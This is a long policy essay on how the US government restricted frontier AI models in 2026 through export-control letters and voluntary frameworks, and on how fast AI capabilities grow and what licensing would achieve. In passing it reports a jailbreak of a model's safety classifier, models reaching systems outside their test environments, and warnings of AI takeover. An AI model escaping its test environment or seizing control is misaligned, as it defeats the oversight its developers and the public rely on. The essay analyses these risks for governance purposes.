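Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out the two legal grounds in the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter. It applies to one company and can be confidential. Kessler told the House committee that it doesn't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licence applications require.

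Neither ground fits well. The regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person. A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer comes back. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which, as Mayer Brown observes, suggests that BIS did not already have it.

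Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the Commerce Department could argue that access to a model gives away some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay casts doubt on this argument by noting that the export rules already leave out compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It concludes that the directive's legal backing is novel and uncertain.

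An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on whether the directive was lawful. Without a ruling, the government can rely on such directives as long as companies would rather negotiate than litigate. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but obeyed it within hours, which was sensible because it wanted its product back quickly. A developer with less to lose from a long court case might litigate instead.

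### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5. Instead it released a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Wingrove and Metz describe these partners as government-approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted release "bad news" and said the government had requested it.

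The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank. OpenAI says it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the preview. Beyond that, there is no public account of what officials tested or what they were waiting for.

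| Model | Basis for the restriction | How long it lasted | Government test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Export control letter, after limited release | 14 days for the first approved organisations; 18 days until controls ended | Not public |
| Fable 5 | Export control letter, after public release | 18 days, plus one to restore service | Not public |
| GPT-5.6 | Request, before public release | 12 days from preview to green light | Not public |

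GPT-5.6 is the closest of these cases to pre-deployment licensing, because officials held the model back before its public release, but it also has the least legal basis. OpenAI said officials had made a request and cited no legal order, so as far as outsiders know, it was free to refuse. But it had just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market. OpenAI objected in its launch post that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, but still waited for approval. If the government had done nothing, the preview would presumably have stayed limited, as it would under a full licensing system, where release requires approval.

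### The framework, the accord and the task force

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

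Most of what outsiders know about its content comes from the June order, which told agencies to include a way for developers to find out whether a model is covered, government access for up to 30 days, and joint selection of early partners. Outsiders do not know whether it contains a standard that a model must meet, or what happens if officials are dissatisfied on day 30. Whether it is a testing agreement or a licence would depend on those two points.

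The next step, a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, looked much less like licensing. Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had reached computer systems outside their test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

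CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump announced the task force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. They also planned a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks, and warned that they would not tolerate late reports. It is unclear what they could do about a late report, since they cannot enforce anything in the accord in court.

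The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the deadlines is a little odd, because a company is due to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit. The accord is a voluntary audit scheme under which companies don't need permission to release a model, and it runs alongside whatever the secret framework requires.

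### Licensing without rules

Critics on both the left and the right call the arrangement a licensing regime. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the June order actually set up an involuntary approval system, and cites the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Conner, from a left-leaning think tank, describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only and the export controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

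The White House says the June order authorises no licensing, preclearance or permits. It describes the system as cooperation with industry, and its fact sheet adds that the administration does not pick winners and losers. Some facts support this position. The order does not require anyone to apply for anything, OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, and the government allowed the release of all three models within three weeks.

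Kessler's testimony makes it difficult to maintain that the review is voluntary. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS had ways to restrict the models of a developer that ignored the voluntary process, and that the industry now knew this. A company that expects an export control letter if it skips a voluntary review has a strong reason to treat the review as compulsory.

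The critics are therefore right about the substance, at least for the summer of 2026, although Conner goes too far in calling the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order. The order disclaimed licensing under one of its sections, and Commerce acted under export law. Formally, the government has the power to block a model, but nobody has a duty to get approval. That would normally favour the developer when evidence is thin, because officials would have to justify an order. But they didn't have to justify much in June. They sent a private letter without specific reasons, and Anthropic had to show that its model was safe enough to return.

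Anthropic did not know what standard Fable had to meet to return. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, since perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible. Reddie agrees that perfect resistance is unattainable. The government evidently accepted less, because Fable returned with a classifier that was better but still breakable. The next developer cannot tell from this case how much improvement the government will require.

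Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out bad motives. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Conner accepts that the June restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed similar ones, but worries that a president could use the same power to hold back a company he disliked, or to give political allies early access, without anyone outside knowing. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing the administration to codify one.

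### The speed of the response

The government acted quickly in this case, despite the common objection that it is too slow to regulate AI. The June order came within about two months of the first restricted release of Mythos, and Commerce acted against Fable three days after its launch. By comparison, the Senate's 2025 bill would have given officials nearly a year just to send Congress a plan recommending licensing requirements.

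Commerce moved quickly in large part because it did not have to wait for a new statute, consult the public, publish a standard or get other departments to sign off. S&P Global reports that Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing about policy made through private letters to individual companies, while Kessler did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Both have a point. Published criteria would have made the decision fairer and easier to check, but officials who had to write them first would probably not have acted until after June.

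Stopping the models took three days from launch, while working out whether they needed to be stopped took more than two weeks of talks and testing, with Anthropic's cooperation, and still produced no public finding. If capabilities grow fast enough that several companies release surprising models in the same month, this assessment could become the bottleneck.

The government was fortunate that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, that their company's concerns reached officials, and that Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled and complied at once. If Anthropic had published the weights, people would have kept running their copies after 12 June. The government's legal position would also have been weaker, because export rules exempt software that has already spread widely.

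## Gradual, fast and discontinuous capability gains

In June 2026 the Commerce Department needed more than two weeks to assess just one company's models. Whether officials will have that long in future depends on how AI capabilities grow. People usually discuss this as "takeoff speed", but the phrase combines four separate questions: how fast capability grows, whether the growth stays on its earlier trend, whether anyone predicted it, and whether it happens inside one company or across the world.

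### Speed, trend, surprise and place

Fast growth can stay on trend. If the longest task that models can complete doubles every three months, it will be 16 times longer after a year, with every model on the predicted curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an online essay that separates fast continuous takeoff from discontinuous takeoff, points out that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth on such a curve can become extremely fast without a break. A break in a trend can also be too small to matter. If a technology improves by 1% a year and then by 10%, it has left its trend, but few people outside the industry would notice.

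Whether a capability gain is surprising depends on what the observer knew. A company that has just bought ten times as many chips may expect its next model to perform above the trend, while outsiders are surprised. A forecast can also get the general level of ability right and miss a particular ability. By early December 2026, the US government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) after recent advances in the field. In response, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering in advance.

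The size of a capability gain depends on whose progress is measured. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's model of that name scored 53 points on an index of general ability, 23 more than Google's previous large model and 12 more than the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. This was a leap for Google, but it did not raise the world's best score, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already had 53.

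Totals can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, and it would have done so even if neither company's growth had accelerated.

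### Definitions of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definitions of takeoff speed in *Superintelligence*, based only on duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, says the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. The moderate category is also too wide to be useful for designing a regulator, since Congress could pass several laws during a six-year takeoff but might not have time to hold a hearing during a two-month one.

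Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who pioneered training AI from human feedback, proposed using economic statistics to distinguish slow from fast takeoffs. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year over four years, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at about 30%.

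*A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises the objection that AI could improve steadily and still fail the test, because its output would be too small to show up in the total until it suddenly became very large. A reply works out when this would happen, assuming that AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, total output first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1 unit, so the total rose from about 1 unit to 2. With a little ordinary growth in human output, that is a full doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow.

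The result changes if AI output grows tenfold a year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. Total output has grown by about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output has followed a smooth exponential curve throughout. Christiano's test therefore measures the rate of growth and does not show whether the trend has breaks.

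*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that economic output is a poor proxy for both. This seems right for licensing. Heron, the imaginary model, could help someone start a pandemic in a year of ordinary economic growth. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff also requires companies to deploy AI widely enough, and for long enough, to double the economy before anything more powerful arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and Christiano's main opponent on the subject, has agreed that AI could develop fairly continuously and still not meet this narrow definition.

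### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures how far a new result departs from the earlier trend. It takes the number of years the trend would have needed to produce the same progress and subtracts the years that actually passed.

Suppose a company's yearly models score 40, 45, 50 and 55 on a test, and the next year's model scores 75. The trend was 5 points a year, so the 20-point gain equals four years of progress. It took one year, so the discontinuity is three years. If the company had waited four years between releases, the same gain would have been on trend.

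The answer depends on the metric. Suppose the length of the longest task a model can complete doubles with every 5 points on the test, so that the five models can complete tasks of up to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 128 hours.

| What someone measures | Previous model | New model | Earlier trend | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 55 points | 75 points | 5 points a year | 3 years |
| Longest task, fitted with an exponential curve | 8 hours | 128 hours | Doubles every year | 3 years |
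| Longest task, fitted with a straight line | 8 hours | 128 hours | About 2.3 hours a year | About 50 years |
| Hours of work per dollar, if running costs rise from $8 to $128 a task | 1 hour | 1 hour | Doubles every year | None; a year behind trend |
| Share of attempts that break into a test network | 0% | 60% | No progress | Impossible to calculate |

All of these rows are correct. AI Impacts tends to use exponential curves when a trend bends upwards, so it would report three years for the longest task. But someone could make the model look unprecedented by choosing the straight line or the break-in rate, or play it down by choosing the work per dollar. A legal definition of a capability jump would therefore have to specify the metric and the shape of the trend in advance.

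AI Impacts recorded only discontinuities of more than ten years of progress, which it classed as moderate, and of more than a hundred, which it classed as large. Those thresholds suit technologies such as shipbuilding, but they are far too coarse for AI. They would exclude a three-year jump, which from GPT-4 in 2023 would have produced something like the models of 2026.

AI Impacts also has a rule for growth that speeds up and stays fast. After one unexpectedly good result it keeps the old trend, and after two in a row it starts a new, steeper one. An observer who follows this rule will therefore record the start of any lasting acceleration as a jump, and learn only later that the jump began a new trend.

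### Arguments for continuity

Christiano's argument for gradual gains is based on competition. Many people are trying to build useful AI, and almost any very useful system has a slightly worse version that would also be worth building. Somebody will probably build the worse version first. By the time the powerful system arrives, weaker versions will have existed for a while, so the final step will be small.

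The history of technology partly supports the expectation of smooth progress. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once, and another five that delivered between ten and a hundred years. These events count against smooth progress, but AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and it warns that this heavily skews its cases towards jumps. Large jumps therefore look rare among technologies in general, though not so rare that a regulator could ignore them.

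Yudkowsky replies that Christiano credits the industry with too much competence. Competition fills a gap only if people know it exists, and they often don't. Also, only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, so if one of them makes a bet that the others consider foolish, nobody will be building a slightly worse version.

Tom Davidson also concluded that capability gains would be continuous, but he used a model based on computing power. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI's abilities depend on how much computation goes into training and how efficiently the algorithms use it. As these grow, AI can do a larger share of all work, including improving AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) describe the earlier model as covering chip research, spending on computing power and the effects of partial automation.

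Partial automation makes the model's takeoff continuous. If AI instantly does a fifth of the tasks in AI research and people concentrate on the rest, research goes 1.25 times as fast. It goes twice as fast when AI does half the tasks, and ten times as fast when AI does nine tenths. The acceleration starts early, when there is still time to notice it, but most of it comes when AI does nearly all the tasks.

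The weak point is the assumption that automation spreads smoothly as computing power grows. The last tenth of research tasks might all depend on the same missing skill, such as judging which experiment is worth running. A single advance could then automate them all at once, and research would jump from ten times its old speed to the limit set by the available computing power. A forecaster who had tracked only the growth in computing power would not have predicted the jump.

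### Arguments for a jump

Yudkowsky argues from human evolution. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have science, cities and spacecraft. A modest change in the brain apparently produced an enormous change in capability, and AI might have similar thresholds.

Christiano has a good answer to this. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, so that ability could go undeveloped until it appeared as a by-product of something else. AI companies, by contrast, deliberately improve the abilities that make money and constantly test for them. The answer is weaker for abilities that no company is trying to develop or sell, such as helping novices with pathogens, which could well arrive as by-products.

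The other main argument is that AI will do AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider systems that can do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. Better software would then provide more and better automated researchers, which would improve the software again. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

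Which effect is stronger depends on how much a given amount of research improves the software. Suppose doubling all the research done so far would make the software four times as efficient, so that the same chips could run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice the work but has four times the workforce, so it takes half the time, and progress accelerates. Now suppose doubling the research makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient. The next doubling still takes twice the work but has only 1.4 times the workforce, so it takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows down. If doubling the research exactly doubles the efficiency, each doubling takes the same amount of time. Eth and Davidson think the evidence allows for acceleration.

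An obvious objection is that training models takes months and experiments need chips, which are in limited supply, so a million AI researchers could have to wait for the same computers. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for training and experiments, so both could keep getting faster. That helps, but it assumes that the savings keep pace with demand for larger experiments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, add two further feedback loops, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. Both would ease the shortage, though building new factories takes much longer than writing new software.

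Even if the feedback argument is correct, it mostly predicts fast continuous gains, because each step is a small improvement on the previous one. The gains would look like a jump only to people who miss the intermediate steps, as outsiders do whenever those steps happen inside a company.

### The evidence from 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose sharply in 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, humans could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

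This is strong evidence that capabilities rose quickly, but almost none that they jumped. Two scores eight months apart do not show whether the models in between improved steadily. There was also no earlier trend to break, because the foundation had just built the test around things that models could not do. The two setups used the same weights but scored 30 points apart, which is another reason to be cautious about metrics.

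Google DeepMind reported steadier progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, which was partly automated but still involved humans. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. His statement is hard to reconcile with the report unless things changed within weeks or the company uses a demanding definition of "significant".

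METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to the end of October. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

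By AI Impacts' measure, two years' progress in one year is a one-year discontinuity, but this gain came from a steeper slope sustained over many models, so it is better described as a new trend. Outsiders cannot fully check the gain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

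Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labour would have to speed up for capability gains to come twice as fast. Capability grows through both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of four to nine. New ideas also run out faster when people find them faster, so Cotra guesses that the current speed-up in labour is about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

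These numbers are shaky because staff may overestimate how much their tools help, and each step squares or multiplies earlier errors. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, has argued that a large speed-up in coding may produce a much smaller one in research. If a researcher spends half the day writing code, making that work instant can at most double their output, unless AI also helps with the other half. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration keeps compounding unimpeded.

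Mythos is the most instructive case for licensing because it looks much more like a jump when judged from public models alone than when internal data is included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress stepped up at Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate. Once METR's internal data points are added, that explanation no longer fits, and the curve gets steeper instead. Size may explain part of the step, since leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. If so, progress might have slowed again once the larger size became normal. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, again above the earlier trend for reasoning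 models.

A general index cannot show whether Mythos jumped in hacking, the ability that alarmed officials, because it averages hacking with everything else. In Anthropic's June comparison, much weaker models wrote the same exploit as Fable. This suggests that some of the ability was already widespread, though the comparison covered only a few tasks and Anthropic had an interest in the result. Other models also advanced quickly. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. Still, even if Mythos was a jump for one company, others were not far behind. Seven months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos, anyone could download a model that did serious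 hacking without help.

Overall, the evidence favours fast continuous gains over gradual or discontinuous ones. A doubled rate at one leading company and a test that went from nearly unsolved to mostly solved in eight months are hard to reconcile with gradual growth. No public measurement shows a frontier model so far above every reasonable trend that fast growth cannot explain it. Confidence in this conclusion should be moderate because much of the best data is secret.

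Informed people still disagree widely about what comes next. In November 2026 Christiano, the leading defender of continuity, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. The warning shows that continuity by itself offers little comfort. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel abandoned an earlier view that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics.

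The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Even on Erdil's view, waiting about two years, until 2029, for a licensing law to work would carry a considerable risk that such AI arrives first.

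### Where a jump first appears

For licensing, when a capability jump becomes detectable may matter more than how large it is. In one kind of jump, a model turns out at the end of training to be far more capable than expected from the trend. The weights are still on the company's servers and the public has no access, so an employee or official who tests the model well can discover the jump before the release decision is made.

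The other kind happens later, during internal use or after release. A company may use a model for its own research and find within weeks that it has a much better successor, or that the model can do far more when thousands of copies work together. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that companies devote roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to their own use of AI as ordinary users get. The figure is imprecise, but the same weights can do more with more computation.

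Even people with good access may disagree about when such a change has happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its share-listing documents that it might be about to meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already met it.

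A model can also become dangerous after release because of how a customer uses it. If Heron can already help with pathogens when training ends in January, a careful test in February can find that ability. But suppose Heron gives a novice no real help until April, when a customer connects it to software that plans laboratory work. A careful February test would then give a correct result, and Heron would still become dangerous in April.

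## How much a licence adds at each speed

The case for licensing depends on four premises. Tests must reveal the danger, which a February test of Heron would not do if the model became dangerous only in April. The harm must come from releasing the model, because a licence would not stop harm the company caused without a release. The regulator must act in time. And the harm must be one that nobody could have corrected afterwards.

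None of these will hold perfectly, but multiplication gives a rough estimate of how much harm a licence averts when each holds only partly.

### The formula

Suppose a company has made a dangerous model. Call the chance that tests reveal the danger *d*. Of the harm that a detected danger would do, call the share that depends on the licensed step *g*, for gate. The chance that the regulator then acts before the harm happens is *t*. Finally, *c* is the share of the remaining harm that society would have prevented or repaired without a licence. The licence averts this share of the harm:

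*d × g × t × (1 − c)*

Losses add up quickly. If all four terms are 0.8, the licence averts only 41% of the harm.

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, and ignoring this can make a licence look much better than it is. Suppose half of all dangers are obvious and half are subtle. Tests catch every obvious danger and a fifth of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Without a licence, society would correct 90% of the harm from obvious dangers and 10% of the harm from subtle ones, or 50% overall. Multiplying the averages (with *g* and *t* set to 1) gives an estimate that the licence averts 30% of the harm. The true figure is 14%, because the tests mostly catch dangers that people would have dealt with anyway.

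The formula is crude in other ways too. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a company that expects an examination may test harder and fix problems before it applies, but the formula counts this benefit only if *d* includes it. Officials will also sometimes hold back a harmless model by mistake, which averts no harm and so belongs with the costs.

### Four cases with invented numbers

Nobody has measured these quantities for frontier models, so the table uses made-up figures meant to be plausible enough to show which inputs matter. The last column assumes a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

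| Case | d | g | t | 1 − c | Share of harm averted | Expected benefit, as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| Fast continuous gains | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 12.6% | 1.26% |
| Jump visible in the unreleased model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 34.6% | 3.46% |
| Jump during internal use | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.09% |

With gradual gains, tests built for the last model work well on the next one and officials have time to use them. But people have already used a very similar model, so they would correct 90% of the harm without a licence. With fast continuous gains, the tests are older than the abilities they are meant to detect, more of the harm comes from internal use, and officials are late half the time.

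A licence works well when a jump in capability shows up in a finished but unreleased model. Officials have one surprising model to examine, it is still on the company's servers, and society has had no practice with anything like it. Officials do better here than with fast continuous gains because they face one hard decision instead of many. A licence helps less when the jump happens during internal use, because the danger usually appears after the last test and much of the harm can occur without a public release.

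Suppose the licence costs 1% of the harm that a dangerous model would do, counting delays, testing, paperwork and any loss of competition. With a 10% chance of danger, the licence has to avert at least 10% of that harm to be worth its cost, which it does only in the two middle cases.

The best and worst cases for a licence in the table are both capability jumps, so a licence doesn't become steadily more useful as AI progress becomes faster or less predictable. Anyone who argues that licensing is necessary because capabilities might jump also needs to specify where the jump would first appear.

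### Which inputs reverse the result

Under gradual gains, the licence would avert 10% of the harm and only break even, even with perfect tests, complete coverage and a regulator that is never late. It would also break even without these improvements if *c*, the share of the harm that society would correct, were 84% instead of 90%.

The licence's benefits and drawbacks are most nearly equal when gains are fast and continuous. The benefits no longer outweigh the drawbacks if the regulator acts in time in 39% of cases instead of 50%, if tests reveal 47% of dangers instead of 60%, or if the chance of danger is 7% instead of 10%. This narrow margin is a concern because the evidence from 2026 suggests that fast continuous gains are the most likely of the four cases, and nobody knows any of these inputs to within ten percentage points.

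The case for a licence is much more robust when the jump in capabilities is visible before release. The licence would still be worth having even if tests missed more than four fifths of dangers.

For a jump during internal use, the tests and the licence's coverage would both have to improve. Perfect tests alone would raise the share of harm averted to 6%, and covering every internal use alone would raise it to 4.5%. If tests revealed 40% of dangers and the licence covered 90% of the harm, it would avert about 11%. With the table's current figures, the licence would not repay its cost even if the model were certain to be dangerous.

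The size of the harm matters as much as any of this. If the harm were ten times larger and the licence cost the same, the cost would be 0.1% of the harm and the licence would need to avert only 1% of it. The licence would then easily be worth its cost under gradual gains, and would fall just short for the jump during internal use. At the original ratio of cost to harm, someone who put the chance of danger at 0.1% instead of 10% would reject the licence in all four cases.

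A legislature also has to pass a single law without knowing which case it will face. If it considered all four equally likely, it would expect the licence to avert 13.6% of the harm on average, which is enough. But nearly two thirds of that comes from the jump visible before release, and the average for the other three cases is only 6.7%.

### Whether people could correct the harm

Gradual growth is supposed to undermine the fourth premise, that nobody could correct the harm afterwards. Some corrections are possible even if nobody licensed the model beforehand. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours of the Commerce Department's letter, and a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack. But switching off a model doesn't undo data theft or deaths, and published weights can't be switched off.

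These examples differ much more in the kind of harm than in the speed of progress. Gradual progress helps most with harms that arrive in small doses. If a model is slightly too good at writing fraudulent emails, a few thousand people lose money, and banks notice and improve their checks before the next model is released. For harms like this, 90% is a reasonable value for *c*.

It isn't reasonable for Heron. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of making a working pathogen by one percentage point. That growth is gradual, but there may be nothing to see until somebody succeeds, and a single success could be a catastrophe. If society could correct only 20% of the harm from a pathogen, the licence under gradual gains would avert 52% of the harm, more than in any row of the table. Tests and officials work best when growth is gradual, so gradual growth makes a licence more valuable for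 harms that come all at once.

This is the most important way to reverse the result, and it weakens the common view that a licence is unnecessary if progress is smooth. That view is right about harms preceded by small warnings. It could also be right about pathogens, but only if governments used the extra years to build other defences, such as stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders.

### What the economic models prove

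Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether it is better to regulate injurers beforehand, as licensing does, or to make them pay for harm afterwards: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

For frontier AI, the first and last of these mostly favour liability. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and courts need to examine a model only after something has gone wrong. The other two favour regulation, because a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and it may be impossible to trace a pathogen back to a conversation with Heron.

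Liability and regulation can both fail to secure a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million and removes a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company that has $40 billion to lose and an even chance of escaping suit faces an expected bill of only $200 million, so it won't buy the safeguard. A regulator could order it to, but if officials wrongly put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, they will calculate an expected harm of $100 million and won't require the safeguard.

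Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) models these weaknesses by assuming that the regulator knows too little about the risk and that the injurer might escape suit or be unable to pay in full. In that case, neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk by the right amount, either can be better than the other, and using both is generally best. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this advice, since it combines government standards with liability for what a model does. But the result supports regulation in general, and a safety standard without a licence would fit it just as well. None of Shavell's four factors concerns how quickly people learn about a new technology.

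*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) is mainly about learning. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Before release, the firm can pay for tests, which give noisy information. After release, people keep learning from the product's use at no direct cost, perhaps at a different speed, and someone can withdraw the product if what they learn is bad enough.

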